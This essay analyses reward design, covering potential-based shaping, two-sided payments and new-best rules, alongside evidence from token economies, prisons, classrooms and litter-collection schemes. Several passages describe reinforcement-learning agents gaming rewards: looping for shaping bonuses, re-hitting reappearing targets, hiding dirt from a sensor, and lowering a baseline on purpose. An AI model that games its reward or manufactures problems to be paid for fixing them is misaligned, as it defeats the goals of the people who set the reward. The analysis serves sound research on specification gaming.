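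With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 for cleaning the room and a charge of 1 for dirtying it have the same effect as a reward of 0.1 for every step that ends with the room clean, because 0.1 per step forever is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. When the agent cleans the room, it receives the full value of the room staying clean in advance, and it loses that amount if the room gets dirty.

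For the cleaning robot, leaving a clean room alone brings 0 because nothing changes, which matches the formula's result of 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. Without counting effort, dirtying the room and cleaning it again brings −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 per cycle, or −0.1 / 0.19 ≈ −0.53 if the cycle repeats forever. Including effort lowers the total to −2.00, compared with 3.26 when the robot earned the same reward for cleaning but there was no charge for dirtying.

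An equal charge for damage makes it impossible to profit from damaging the room and then repairing it, whatever the numbers. In the earlier condition for a profit, γ(b − r) > d + pf, the equal charge sets the fine f equal to the payment b. The chance of detection p becomes 1, because whoever measures the room to pay for improvement can also measure it to charge for deterioration. The condition is then γ(b − r) > d + b, which cannot hold because the left side is at most b and the right side is at least b. Since the agent at best breaks even, a designer can make the payment as large as the work requires without making sabotage attractive.

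An equal charge removes the incentive only if each inspection measures the change since the previous one. If an inspector checks the floor every evening and pays or charges for the difference since the evening before, nobody earns anything for a mess made at noon and cleaned up at one. If the inspector comes only when a patient reports a spill, and pays for its removal, the inspection records only improvements, so patients are never charged for making spills even if the rule requires it.

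Charging the robot for the state of the room includes charging it for dirt that visitors bring in. Under a state payment, the robot likewise loses income while the floor is dirty, even if it didn't make the mess. A person might reasonably resent being penalized for other people's dirt.

On the other hand, an equal charge penalizes useful messes only lightly, such as emptying a cupboard to clean it. If the disorder lasts one step, the charge of 1 and the later payment of 1 leave the robot only 0.1 worse off, which it can recover if the cupboard ends up with a higher score than it had before. With a fine of 3 for making a mess, the same job would leave the robot 2.1 worse off, and it might learn not to clean cupboards.

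So rewarding change did not by itself cause the problem with the bicycle. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this directly by giving agents two forms of reward based on the same distances. The agents had to cross a small grid from one corner to the other through a single gap, either in a wall or in a line of lava that ended the attempt, and they could see only the squares near them. In the one-sided version, an agent earned a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank and lost nothing when it moved away. None of 20 runs learned the task, and nearly all the trained agents' attempts ended in loops. An attempt that ran out of time collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses, while reaching the goal earned at most 1. With the potential-based form, the agents eventually succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the wall and 61 per cent with the lava.

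The comparison is fair because nothing else about the training differed, but its result depends on the size of the bonus. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that stepping back and forth between two squares forever was worth about 2.0 after discounting. If the bonus had been several times smaller, the goal might have been worth more than the loop.

### What the equal charge leaves to the designer

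Potential-based shaping adds the same constant to the return from everything the agent might do, so if the designer provides no other reward, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The table gives the return, including the robot's effort, from four rules in the two-state room.

| Rule | Clean room, left alone | Clean room, dirtied and cleaned for ever | Dirty room, left alone | Dirty room, cleaned once and kept clean |
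|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for cleaning, no charge for dirtying | 0 | 3.26 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 for each step that ends clean | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 for cleaning, charge of 1 for dirtying | 0 | −2.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Potential-based shaping alone | −1.00 | −2.47 | 0 | −0.20 |

A robot with potential-based shaping alone leaves a dirty room dirty, because cleaning it carries an effort penalty of 0.2 and the shaping rewards eventually cancel out. Potential-based shaping can help a robot reach a goal set by another reward, whereas the plain two-sided reward sets a goal of its own. That suits the cleaning robot, but it would give the soccer robot a small reward for every moment in contact with the ball. A designer who only wanted to hint at where the soccer robot should stand would do better with potential-based shaping.

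The two-sided payment also depends on Φ measuring the right thing. If Φ counts dirt under a rug as clean floor, the payment rewards a robot for covering dirt just as a state payment would, and the charge for deterioration never applies because the sensor detects none. With potential-based shaping, a poor Φ cannot change the optimum, but it can misdirect the agent during learning. On the grid with lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared straight-line distance to the goal with the length of the shortest safe path. The straight line often led into the lava. When agents could see a square seven cells wide, the average success rate over the whole of training was 0.56 without shaping, 0.84 with the shortest safe path and 0.45 with straight-line distance. The difference between straight-line distance and no shaping could easily have been chance.

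Ng and colleagues suggested that an ideal Φ would equal the best return obtainable from each state, which would leave the agent only values of zero to learn. But a designer who knew those returns would hardly need to train the agent, so in practice Φ is an estimate. Murphy mentions a proof that, for agents that store a separate value for every state in a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to using Φ as the initial guess for those values. A good guess therefore saves training time, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

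#### When the episode ends

Most training takes place in episodes that end, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. Because the agent can influence where it finishes, this term can change which behavior is best. For example, if Φ scores a meal-delivery robot's nearness to the kitchen, the robot could gain by abandoning a delivery and heading for the kitchen as time runs out. Forbes and colleagues describe Marek Grześ's 2017 remedy, which counts the final state's score as zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of this remedy. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, every finite attempt that misses the goal then has the same return, however close it came. The paper therefore argues that a designer might prefer to relax the guarantee so that the agent learns faster.

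Setting the last score to zero can make dying bring more immediate extra reward than moving towards the goal. In the grid experiments, the score Φ was −1 at the start, rose towards zero closer to the goal, and reached zero only at the end. Falling into lava ended the episode, so the score jumped straight to zero. Halfway along, with straight-line distances, a step into the lava brought about 0.5 in extra reward, while the best step towards the goal brought about 0.12. Dying was never the best policy, because the extra rewards came to the same total over a whole episode either way, but an agent at the beginning of training has not yet learned to account for whole episodes. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, agents with the wider view died in 53 per cent of early attempts with straight-line shaping, against 23 per cent without shaping.

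For the plain two-sided payment, the return from an episode of T steps is

(1 − γ) Σ γᵗΦ(s_{t+1}) + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summed over t = 0 to T − 1.

The weights on the scores after the start add up to 1, so the agent earns a weighted average of the scores of the states it reaches, with extra weight on the last one, minus its starting score. In a 100-step episode, that extra weight is practically zero when γ is 0.9 and 37 per cent when γ is 0.99. With no discounting it is 100 per cent, and the formula reduces to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the first and last states.

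This is a weakness on a ward, where few people would value Friday's token much less than Monday's. Suppose a floor is clean on Monday morning and the staff settle accounts on Sunday night. A patient who lets the floor get dirty on Monday and cleans it on Sunday loses a token and gets it back, so he ends the week with as many tokens as a patient who kept it clean throughout. If the staff instead gave a token for each clean morning, the second patient would finish several tokens ahead. The equal charge removes the profit from making a mess, but it gives almost no reward for keeping the floor clean during the week.

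Even with some discounting, a patient agent may find upkeep not worth the effort. Suppose γ is 0.99 and visitors dirty a room ten steps after every cleaning. Cleaning the room earns the robot 1, minus 0.2 for effort, but ten steps later it is charged 1, which is discounted to 0.90. The robot loses 0.10 overall, so it will leave the room dirty. To make cleaning worthwhile, the designer would have to raise both the payment and the charge to a little over 2. A state payment of a fixed amount per step avoids this problem because it does not shrink as the agent becomes more patient.

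The starting score, Φ(s₀), is a constant only if the agent cannot affect it. A pupil can lower it by failing the September test on purpose, and an equal charge for damage does not penalize this because the charge applies only to declines after the starting score is set.

#### When learning goes wrong anyway

A guarantee about the best policy does not let us predict which policy training will find. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained agents to collect reward in a grid world while obeying a safety rule. Their method also trains a backup policy, which takes over when the main policy's proposed action is too risky. The safety rule concerned events over several steps, so they added a marker to each state to show how far a violation had progressed.

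They then tried two kinds of shaping, both of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to help the backup policy learn to be safe. One Φ was calculated from how close the marker was to a violation, and the other was the number of steps the marker needed to return to its starting position. Shaping with closeness to a violation made learning somewhat less stable, and the agent settled on an inferior policy. Shaping with the distance back to the start made learning more stable, and the agent reached the optimum.

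The gap was wider when Goodall and Belardinelli applied the same shaping to a different method, which subtracts a weighted penalty for breaking the rule from the agent's reward. Shaping based on closeness to a violation made the agent so cautious that it earned no reward, whereas shaping based on the distance back to the start improved both its safety and its performance. The researchers blame the weighted penalty, which small changes can throw off balance. The experiment used a single grid world, and the more successful Φ gave forbidden states an infinite score. The theorem usually assumes that Φ is bounded, so this is not a pure test of it. The experiment still shows that two rewards of the approved form can lead to very different agents.

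Some failures remain unexplained. On the grid with a wall, when agents could see only a square five cells wide, three of ten runs with shortest-path shaping got stuck in loops and never learned, although every run without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward their Φ gave an agent for each step it stood still. They shifted all the scores so that standing still earned a negative reward instead, but two of ten runs still failed. The benefits can also be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ways of shaping a humanoid robot's rewards and found that the potential-based form sped up learning only marginally. Its advantage was that changing the size of the rewards affected the result much less.

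### Paying only for a new best

A designer who does not want to penalize deterioration can instead reward each improvement only once. The agent then earns a reward only when the score exceeds its previous high, and the reward equals the difference. An agent riding a bicycle is rewarded only for coming closer to the goal than it has ever been, so its first circle may earn a little and its second earns nothing. A boat agent that can score for each target only once gains nothing by staying in a lagoon to hit targets that reappear.

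The rule caps total reward at the difference between the highest possible score and the starting score. A robot that starts in a dirty room can earn at most 1 by cleaning it. If it starts in a clean room, it can earn nothing, and it would lose 1.47 in effort by dirtying and cleaning the room forever.

Applying the rule requires keeping a record of the best score so far. Two robots may each take a room from dirty to clean in exactly the same way, but only one should be rewarded because the other already received its reward last week. A reward function of the form R(s,a,s′) cannot distinguish these cases unless the state includes the record. Adding it is straightforward in principle, and the marker that Goodall and Belardinelli attached to each state served a similar purpose. The agent also needs access to the record. Otherwise, the same action sometimes earns a reward and sometimes does not,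 for no reason the agent can observe.

Once the record is part of the state, the earlier algebra applies to it. Because the record never falls, rewarding each rise is the same as rewarding rises and charging equally for falls, which is equivalent to a state reward for the record. The agent therefore has good reason to set a high record early, but no reason to maintain that level afterwards. If visitors dirty the room the next day, the robot will not clean it again, because it has already received all the available reward.

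This makes the rule better suited to lasting achievements than to upkeep. A pupil who has learned to read will not usually forget how, so it is sensible to pay once for each new level of reading, but a floor needs cleaning every day.

Measurement errors also do more harm under a new-best rule. Suppose a faulty scale gives someone in a weight-loss scheme a reading two kilograms too low. With a two-sided payment, they lose the undeserved reward at the next accurate weighing. Under a new-best rule, they keep it, but earn nothing more until their real weight falls below the false record. Someone who can be weighed as often as they like can keep trying until an error gives them a low reading, and be paid for it.

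Wiping the record at the start of each month would bring back the original problem, though staff might want to do it so that people who have reached their best have something to work for again. If the new record starts from the room's state on the first of the month, the cleaning robot can dirty the room the evening before, at an effort penalty of 0.1, and clean it the next morning. Its net reward is 0.62, the same as when effort was the only penalty for dirtying.

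## What gaming the token economy studies recorded

Psychologists who ran or reviewed token economies recorded patients and prisoners cheating, mostly by getting tokens or goods without earning them. Clear cases of someone causing a problem to earn tokens by removing it are much harder to find, although critics of rewards have long feared something very similar.

### Goods without work

In their 1972 review, Kazdin and Bootzin discussed how people got around token rules. Some patients stole tokens, and others got back-up reinforcers from fellow patients instead of buying them. Some conduct happened out of the staff's sight. Robert Ross, a psychologist who worked with young offenders, remarked that delinquents found loopholes in the rules.

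None of this depends on whether a ward pays for states or for changes, but the thefts show that some patients looked for an easier way to get the goods than the staff intended. A patient who creates problems must do that too, and must also notice that the ward pays for removing them.

People might want to get round the rules of a token economy when their leisure depends on it, as it did in one Alabama prison. Milan, Wood and colleagues (1974), in *Applied Behavior Analysis and the Imprisoned Adult Felon*, describe a token economy on one cellblock of the Draper Correctional Center, a maximum-security institution for men. It ran for 420 days from November 1970, with 56 inmates in all and about 22 at a time. They typically earned 60 points each for getting up on time, making the bed, cleaning the area around it and looking neat, and another 120 for assigned maintenance work. They had to spend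 60 points for each hour in the television room, the poolroom, the lounge or elsewhere in the prison.

At those prices, an inmate who did everything asked of him on a weekday morning had 360 points, and five hours of television that evening cost 300. If he watched that much every evening, he needed more than a week to save the 450 points for a pack of cigarettes, unless he also studied, which earned about two points a minute. He therefore had much to gain from slipping into the television room without paying, or from getting his cigarettes through someone else.

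Milan and colleagues expected both. They kept the points in personal accounts so that inmates could not pass them around and "bootleg" the goods, and they fined anyone who entered a room without paying. These precautions are evidence of what the designers thought might happen, so we should not count them as cases of gaming. But one of the project's five experiments tested whether rewarding conduct incompatible with rule-breaking would reduce rule-breaking within the token economy, so inmates were evidently breaking its rules.

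We can't simply blame the tokens for any cheating that took place. According to Milan and colleagues, inmates in ordinary prisons, which rely on punishment, already deceive the staff, coerce one another and sometimes use elaborate schemes to train the officers. To find out whether tokens made prisoners more devious, someone would have to compare cheating on the cellblock before and after the token economy began.

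### Beds that failed inspection

The Draper inspections look like a promising place to look for people who learn to do a task wrong so that they can earn a reward for correcting it. Between 5:30 and 7:30 each weekday morning, an inmate reported that he had finished his tasks and then walked round with a staff member who checked them. To pass, a bed needed its sheets and first blanket tucked tightly all round, any second blanket folded at the foot, and the pillow flattened at the head. If the bed failed, the staff member explained what was wrong, and the inmate could fix it and still earn all 60 points.

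An inmate could thus earn points by making a bad bed, hearing about its faults and correcting them. This rewarded the correction of misconduct but gave him no reason to fail on purpose, unless he enjoyed the attention. He earned 60 points whether the bed passed at the first or second attempt, and he could earn them only once a morning, so failing first would have meant extra work for no extra points.

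The rule did let an inmate leave a corner of his bed untucked and hope that it passed, since he lost only time if it did not. Some inmates had better odds than others, because the correctional officer who did most of the weekday ratings was known to be stricter with some men than with others. Offering a sloppy bed for inspection is an attempt to pass off poor work as good, which is more like hiding dirt under a rug than making dirt.

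The rule would have been risky if the staff had awarded separate points for corrections, say 20 for each fault an inmate put right. A man who could make a perfect bed would have earned more by leaving three faults in it and then fixing them. Teachers face the same choice when they praise or reward a pupil for correcting a mistake. The pupil has a reason to make mistakes if a corrected answer earns more than one that was right the first time, but not if it earns the same, as at Draper.

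### Mornings without pay

A classroom experiment with delinquent girls comes nearest to showing people bargaining with their own conduct. In *Modification of classroom behavior of institutionalized female adolescent offenders*, Meichenbaum, Bowers and Ross (1968) first rewarded the girls for good behaviour only in the afternoon. Their behaviour improved in the afternoon, but it didn't improve in the morning until the experimenters began rewarding it then too.

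The girls may simply have learned when good behaviour was rewarded. People often do less of a task when it earns them nothing, as Ayllon and Azrin's patients did when they received their tokens before the day's work. Or the girls may have deliberately held back good behaviour in the morning until they were rewarded for it. Their later improvement shows that they were able to behave well then, but girls with no such plan would also have improved once the rewards began.

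In neither explanation do the girls misbehave in order to be paid for stopping. If they had, their morning behaviour should have become worse than it was before the programme, but it stayed the same. Once payment covered the whole day, it rewarded good behaviour rather than stopping bad behaviour, so a girl who disrupted a lesson in order to calm down again would have earned less. Even an open threat to behave only for money would show only that a girl was withholding good behaviour until she was paid.

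Other classroom programmes give some reason to prefer the simpler explanation. In one, disruptive children who could earn tokens only in the afternoon behaved no better in the morning, much like the delinquent girls. In another, better work on assignments spread from the morning session to the afternoon. Good conduct seems to spread in some classes and not in others, and it can fail to spread even when nobody is withholding it to get more rewards.

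Still, the order of events could have taught the girls something. Milan and colleagues point out that participants in a token economy can see themselves as paying the staff to do things. Meichenbaum and his co-workers started paying for good behavior in the mornings after it had failed to improve there. A girl who noticed this might conclude that she could get paid for something by refusing to do it for free. She could then withhold good behavior on purpose, even if nobody had planned to do so the first time.

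### The bribery objection

Parents and teachers often object to rewards as bribes, and one version of the objection is that children will create problems in order to be rewarded for stopping. Suppose a teacher gives a disruptive boy sweets for settling down, while a girl who was quiet all morning gets none. Both children can see that the sweets go to someone who was disruptive first, so both have a reason to be disruptive tomorrow.

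The argument is stronger for misbehaviour than for dirt, because a child may enjoy shouting. Any payment large enough to make stopping worthwhile also makes the outburst more attractive than it was, so no effective payment is small enough to be safe. If sweets regularly follow outbursts, the child may learn to have more outbursts without working any of this out.

In an example from the magazine Today's Parent, six-year-old Ben throws a tantrum in a shop, and his mother gives him sweets to stop him yelling. The magazine calls the sweets a bribe because they come before the good behaviour, and suggests that Ben instead earn a sticker in each shop where he waits quietly. A tantrum would then lose him a sticker.

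Timing is only part of the problem. If Ben's mother held back the sweets until he had been quiet for a full minute, they would be a reward by the magazine's definition, because they came after the good behaviour. But Ben would still need to throw a tantrum to get them. The stickers work better because he can earn one without ever yelling. A teacher who always gives rewards after the good behaviour can therefore make the same mistake as a parent who bribes.

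In *Tangible reinforcers*, O'Leary, Poulos and Devine (1972) discussed objections to rewards such as prizes, sweets, cigarettes and money, ranging from bribery to harmful effects on behaviour. They accepted that tangible rewards had been shown to change certain behaviours, but thought their misuse "all too frequent" and recommended trying less powerful methods first.

That advice is sensible on other grounds, but it could make this problem worse. If adults offer sweets only when milder methods have failed, a child qualifies for them by continuing to misbehave through the milder methods. The sweets may reward good conduct, but the child still has to misbehave to get into the scheme. Any programme that selects participants for their problems has this weakness to some degree, and most treatment programmes select people that way because they are the ones who need treatment.

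The difficulty arises even in schemes that reward the absence of trouble. A man already in the Italian prison's sticker scheme could only lose by an incident, but a man who wanted to get in might have seen something to gain from one. *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* reports that four groups of four men started one after another, so the later groups could have heard about the stickers while they waited. A reader could check for this effect by seeing whether incidents became more common among the waiting prisoners once the first group had begun.

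### What happened when classmates watched

Christy (1975), in *Does use of tangible rewards with individual children affect peer observers?*, tested the part of the objection that concerns onlookers. In each of two preschool classes, with children aged three and a half to six, Christy chose three children who seldom stayed in their seats and started giving them food for sitting, adding one child at a time. The teacher told each of them what the food was for. The other children could see this, but got neither food nor the teacher's attention for sitting.

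The others did not leave their seats more often or become more aggressive or disruptive, so watching does not seem to have led them to misbehave. Classmates who had also been poor sitters suddenly sat more. This soon wore off, but by the end of the study every child was sitting better than before. The children complained, mostly by asking for rewards of their own, but they did so less often as the study went on.

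This is the most direct test of the fear among these studies, and its result is reassuring. The test is particularly useful because the classes included other poor sitters, who had the best chance of being chosen next and so the most to gain from staying restless, but they sat down instead. They may have thought that sitting would get them the food, which was partly correct.

The reassurance has limits. An adult prisoner might work out that restless people are picked for the scheme, even if a four-year-old may not. Christy also suspected that the result was good partly because the teacher gave the children plenty of attention for other things they did well and ignored their complaints. The children might have behaved differently if the teacher had given food to whoever complained loudest. And because the scheme rewarded sitting, a chosen child gained nothing by getting up in order to sit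 down again. The experiment therefore tests whether children misbehave to get into a scheme, but not whether they misbehave repeatedly under a rule that rewards them each time they stop.

Watching others get rewards can also hurt performance. In a puzzle experiment, children who saw another child receive praise did better at first but later fell below their starting scores, until they got some praise themselves. Doing badly would not have earned them any payment, so discouragement seems a more likely explanation than strategy.

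Researchers in the 1970s gave more attention to a different objection, that rewards reduce people's interest in the rewarded activity. Greene, Sternberg and Lepper (1976), in *Overjustification in a Token Economy*, let 44 schoolchildren choose among four mathematics games for 13 school days, then divided them into four groups of 11. In three groups, each child earned credit towards school awards for time spent on two particular games, while children in the fourth earned it for time spent on any of the four. Children in the first three groups spent more time on their two games while the rewards lasted. After the rewards stopped, children in two of those groups spent less time on their two games than the fourth group did.

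The drop fits a loss of interest, which Greene and colleagues had set out to find, better than it fits a strike, although in both cases someone does less once the rewards end. The children could still play the other games, and the experimenters had designed the last phase so that nobody would expect a reward for anything. With nobody to bargain with, the children had little reason to strike.

The children in their experiment also wrote down their own starting and stopping times, so they could cheat more simply by entering false ones. The instructions warned them that they would lose the credit for a wrong entry, and an observer came every day to check. These researchers, too, had foreseen false reports. I can find no sign that they also considered manufactured problems, but the children could not have profited from one under the experiment's rule.

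### How many cases there are

The table separates conduct that people reported seeing from conduct that they only suspected or feared.

| Conduct | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing tokens, or getting goods from other patients | Observed | Kazdin and Bootzin's 1972 review |
| Finding loopholes in the rules | Observed, but reported only in general terms | Ross's remark about delinquents |
| Holding back good behaviour until it pays | Suspected | The girls taught by Meichenbaum and his co-workers |
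| Misbehaving to get into a reward scheme | Feared; one test found no sign of it | The bribery objection; Christy |
| Misbehaving in order to earn a reward for stopping | Feared | The bribery objection; Today's Parent |
| "Manipulation for secondary gains" in prisons | Feared | A US commission quoted by Milan and colleagues |

In 1973, the National Advisory Commission on Criminal Justice Standards and Goals doubted that tokens would suit a reformatory, because it thought manipulation for secondary gain was less common in the mental hospitals where the method had worked. A secondary gain is an advantage that someone gets from a symptom or complaint, such as being let off work. The phrase could cover a prisoner who acts disturbed to earn tokens for calming down, but the commission gave no example, and the phrase could equally refer to ordinary malingering.

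None of these studies directly documents a manufactured problem. The case of the delinquent girls comes closest, but it is better described as a strike. The Sicilian firefighters are still the best evidence that people will manufacture problems, and they were working for money outside any treatment programme.

### Why direct cases are so few

Patients and pupils may hardly ever create problems in order to be rewarded for fixing them. The long-stay patients at Anna State Hospital were apathetic, and a few did not respond to tokens at all. A patient who won't make a bed for a token is unlikely to unmake one to earn a token for making it again. This explanation is less convincing for young prisoners, who had the energy to create problems and a strong interest in cigarettes.

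The rules themselves probably prevented much of this gaming. At Draper, an inmate could earn points for making his bed only once each morning, when it was already unmade from the night. He could earn points for sweeping the hall whether or not it was dirty, and he earned study points by passing a test on each unit, so taking longer earned him no more. The Italian prisoners earned stickers for quiet days, and Christy's children earned food for sitting. Under all of these rules, causing a problem earned nothing extra. The designers may not have had manufactured problems in mind, but most of these schemes would have made it hard to profit from one.

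This explains the lack of cases in such programmes. But if nobody could gain from making a mess, we can learn little from that lack about what the same people would have done if they had been paid for each mess they cleared up. A programme that pays for litter comes closer to that rule.

Poor detection could also have hidden some cases. Researchers at Draper measured inmates' conduct with unusual care. On 28 mornings, the correctional officer and a member of the research staff toured the cellblock together and scored every man separately, agreeing 96 per cent of the time. The researchers also found no significant difference in the officer's standard when he worked alone. But the inspections were designed to establish whether a bed was properly made at that moment, not who had unmade it or why.

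A more serious difficulty is that manufactured problems can make a programme look better on the usual measure of success. Suppose a patient wiped up three spills a week before a ward began paying for it and nine a week afterwards. The patient could be attending to spills that used to stay on the floor, or could be knocking over cups. A researcher who counts only the wiping will record the same threefold improvement either way. To tell the difference, someone has to count all the spills, including those nobody cleaned up.

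I think the most likely explanation is that the rules prevented most cases and hardly anyone looked for the rest. *Use of a token economy with seriously mentally ill patients* responds to the common criticisms that token economies do not work, that their benefits do not carry over to other settings, and that they are humiliating, abusive, impractical, out of date or too uniform for individual patients. The absence of gaming from this list is weak evidence about what happened on wards, but it suggests that gaming did not much trouble professionals. People seldom set up studies to count something that does not trouble them.

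The poor quality of much of the research makes it even harder to draw conclusions from what the studies leave out. Ross and McKay (1980), in *Behavioral Approaches to Treatment in Corrections*, found that only a minority of the published studies of these programmes in correctional institutions were adequate. In schools, according to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, meta-analyses report large average benefits from token economies, but one evaluation found the methods of the single-case studies too weak to classify token economies as a best practice. Many studies also leave it unclear what a programme rewarded, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone could have exploited the rule.

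Even a perfect study would leave room for doubt with so few people. If staff had watched all 56 Draper inmates constantly and seen none of them manufacture a problem, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent among similar men. On a ward of 45, that would be about two people, each of whom could manufacture problems repeatedly.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could answer the question, and Greene and colleagues offer a good model. They rewarded every group, so that the groups differed only in what the reward depended on, and they kept everyone who dealt with the children from knowing which child was in which group. In a similar experiment on spills, one group would earn a token for each spill they wiped up, and another would earn tokens at about the same rate for a table that was dry at set times. Observers who did not know which rule applied would count every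 spill from the start. If the first group spilled more than the second, and the difference disappeared when the groups exchanged rules, that would be good evidence that people were making spills to earn tokens.

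## Paying for rubbish collected or for clean ground

Litter is convenient for comparing the two ways of paying because researchers can count what lies on the ground whether or not anyone picks it up. Paying for each bag of rubbish is a one-sided payment for change, since it rewards an improvement but deducts nothing for whatever the collector drops in the meantime. All five premises for profitable mess-making can easily hold under this scheme, because dropping a wrapper is easy and hardly anyone can trace it. Paying for ground that is clean at inspection is a state payment. Huffman, Grossnickle and colleagues (1995), in *Litter Reduction*, reviewed 59 studies of ways to reduce litter, but most tried signs, appeals, education or changes to the surroundings.

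### Bags and yards in a housing project

Chapman and Risley (1974), in *Anti-Litter Procedures in an Urban High-Density Area*, tried both kinds of payment in a low-income housing project where 132 children aged 4 to 13 lived. They repeatedly counted the pieces of litter in randomly selected yards. Paying children for the volume of rubbish they collected reduced the count only slightly. Paying them for cleaning assigned yards reduced it markedly in all the sampled yards, even though new litter accumulated quickly.

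So paying by volume brought in rubbish without making the yards much cleaner. *An Investigation of Littering Behavior in a Provincial Park* (Burr, 1980), a thesis that reviews the early litter experiments, explains that the experimenters measured more litter while paying by volume because children had filled their bags with household and commercial rubbish. Litter in the yards had fallen a little, so the extra was presumably in the bags.

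Handing in a bag of kitchen rubbish is closer to a false report than to a manufactured problem, because the rubbish was never on the ground and no yard got dirtier. It may not even have been dishonest, since a seven-year-old told that a bag of rubbish earns money could reasonably think that rubbish from the kitchen bin counts.

These children would have wasted their effort by making litter, since tipping the kitchen bin onto the grass and gathering everything up fills the same bag as emptying the bin straight into it. Littering becomes worthwhile only if the person paying insists on seeing the rubbish leave the ground. Partial supervision could therefore make matters worse, because a child who would have harmlessly passed off kitchen rubbish as litter now has a reason to scatter it first.

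Some children could have done this anyway without affecting the yard counts, because rubbish scattered after one count and picked up before the next would appear in neither. To detect it, the researchers would have had to record what arrived in each yard as well as what was lying there.

Honest children could also have earned a lot by filling bags without lowering the litter count much. A cardboard box takes up as much room as hundreds of sweet wrappers but counts as one piece of litter. Suppose a yard contains two boxes and 98 wrappers. A child who picks up only the boxes collects most of the volume but reduces the count by 2 per cent.

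Payment by the bag gave even a child who picked up everything in sight a reason to stop early. Suppose it takes 100 pieces to fill a bag. With 50 pieces in each yard, the child has to clear two yards to get paid, but with five in each yard, the child has to clear twenty, which is ten times the work for the same payment. When the payment is for a clean yard, the child has to pick up those last five pieces to get paid. This difference alone could account for much of the result, even if no child cheated.

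Of these explanations, only the one involving household and commercial rubbish is based on a report of what the children did. Those involving bulky items and early stopping are plausible but unrecorded, and the result offers no specific evidence of manufactured litter. The experiment is good evidence that payment by volume can fail to clean a neighbourhood, but much weaker evidence about why.

### Other differences between the two payments

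Chapman and Risley assigned each child a yard when they paid for clean yards, but not when they paid for rubbish collected, and the assignment may have helped by itself. A child responsible for one yard might ask the neighbours to stop dropping things there, or feel embarrassed if it looks bad, whereas no child is responsible for rubbish that anyone may collect. To separate the two effects, a researcher could assign every child a yard, then pay half of them for bags filled there and the other half for keeping it clean.

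The rates of pay also matter, because a bag and a yard take different amounts of work. Equal payments for them would not give equal wages, and a generous enough wage might have got the yards cleaned under either rule. The researchers also tried their procedures one after another at the same project, so the later ones benefited from children who already knew the work, and perhaps from yards that were already a little cleaner.

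Cleaner yards may also stay clean more easily. *The Power of a Bad Example* (2015) cites field experiments in which people littered more where there was already litter. If this happened in the housing project, a modest early advantage for one kind of payment would have grown as residents littered less in the cleaner yards. That is welcome in practice, but the difference in litter could overstate how much the children responded to the payment.

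Cleaning can also encourage people to litter. *The Power of a Bad Example* reports an experiment in which the researchers drastically reduced cleaning in a randomly chosen part of a residential area for three months. Some people there started to clean up after themselves, which suggests that they had been leaving the job to the cleaners. Residents who know that children will collect rubbish for money might similarly become careless. If litter increased under a scheme that pays by the bag, it could therefore come from neighbours who gain nothing from the payment, rather than from collectors making work for themselves.

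The state payment may also not have been purely for the state of the yard. In their summary, Chapman and Risley describe paying children for cleaning their yards, while Burr describes paying for clean yards. If a child whose yard had stayed clean got nothing, this was another payment for change. The distinction probably made little difference, because litter arrived so fast that few yards can have stayed clean for long. When a yard gets dirty by itself, a child gains nothing by dirtying it further, provided there is only one payment per inspection.

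### When paying by the bag works

Paying by the bag has worked elsewhere. Burr recounts an experiment by Burgess, Clark and Hendee at children's Saturday matinees in 1971. On ordinary Saturdays, 19 per cent of the litter in the theatre ended up in the right place. Giving the children litterbags raised this to 31 per cent, and telling them to use the bags raised it to 57 per cent. Offering 10 cents for a used bag raised it to 94 per cent. At a second theatre, offering a free ticket for a used bag brought the figure to 95 per cent, compared with an average of 16 per cent without any programme.

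Bringing rubbish from home would have inflated these percentages, but the children must still have cleaned up most of the floor. Suppose the theatre normally generates 100 units of litter, with 81 left on the floor. If the children had left all 81 there, they would have had to bring in about 1,250 units from outside to reach 94 per cent.

The theatre offer was harder to exploit than the one in the housing project. The researchers gave out the bags at the door and paid for a used bag, so a child had little reason to fill it with as much rubbish as possible. The film lasted an afternoon, and nobody had household rubbish within reach. Burr cautions that many people think it acceptable to drop cups and wrappers in a theatre, and that children are easy to influence.

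*Cost and Effectiveness of Litter Removal Procedures in an Amusement Park* (Casey and Lloyd, 1977) describes a scheme that gave children free rides for bags of litter. Casey and Lloyd calculated that this was about two and a half times as effective as employing cleaners, at about the same cost. The children could have filled their bags from the park's bins, but they were on holiday and the crowd kept changing, so a child who discovered this trick had little time to use it or teach it to others. According to Burr, litter on the ground fell, so the children cannot have filled their bags entirely from bins. He objects that the study does not discuss whether the children dropped less litter themselves.

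A psychiatric ward differs from all three places. The housing project was not a token economy, because the children lived at home and could ignore the offer without losing their leisure or comforts. The easy way for them to exploit it was to fetch rubbish from elsewhere. A patient on a locked ward who is paid by the bag has few places to fetch rubbish from, so it might be easier to make some by tearing up a newspaper. The children's conduct is therefore a poor guide to how often patients would make rubbish.

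Researchers can distinguish collected litter from imported rubbish by planting their own litter. Burr did this at a Canadian campground in 1979, with 293 camping groups over five weeks. He counted the litter left at each campsite and the planted pieces that disappeared from the roadsides. Leaflets and litterbags made no significant difference at the campsites. In the week when he offered rewards, campers left less litter and picked up more of the planted pieces. They could not have improved either count by filling a bag with kitchen waste. But because he offered rewards in only one week, Burr could not entirely separate their effect from anything else unusual about that week or its campers.

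### Hidden marks

Hayes, Johnson and Cone (1975), in *The Marked Item Technique*, found a way to pay for collecting litter without paying for new litter. On the grounds of a federal youth correctional facility, they placed litter with marks only they could recognise among the existing rubbish. Inmates could volunteer to collect litter, and anyone who handed in a marked piece received money or special privileges. Burr reports that the researchers concluded the method seemed effective at getting existing litter picked up.

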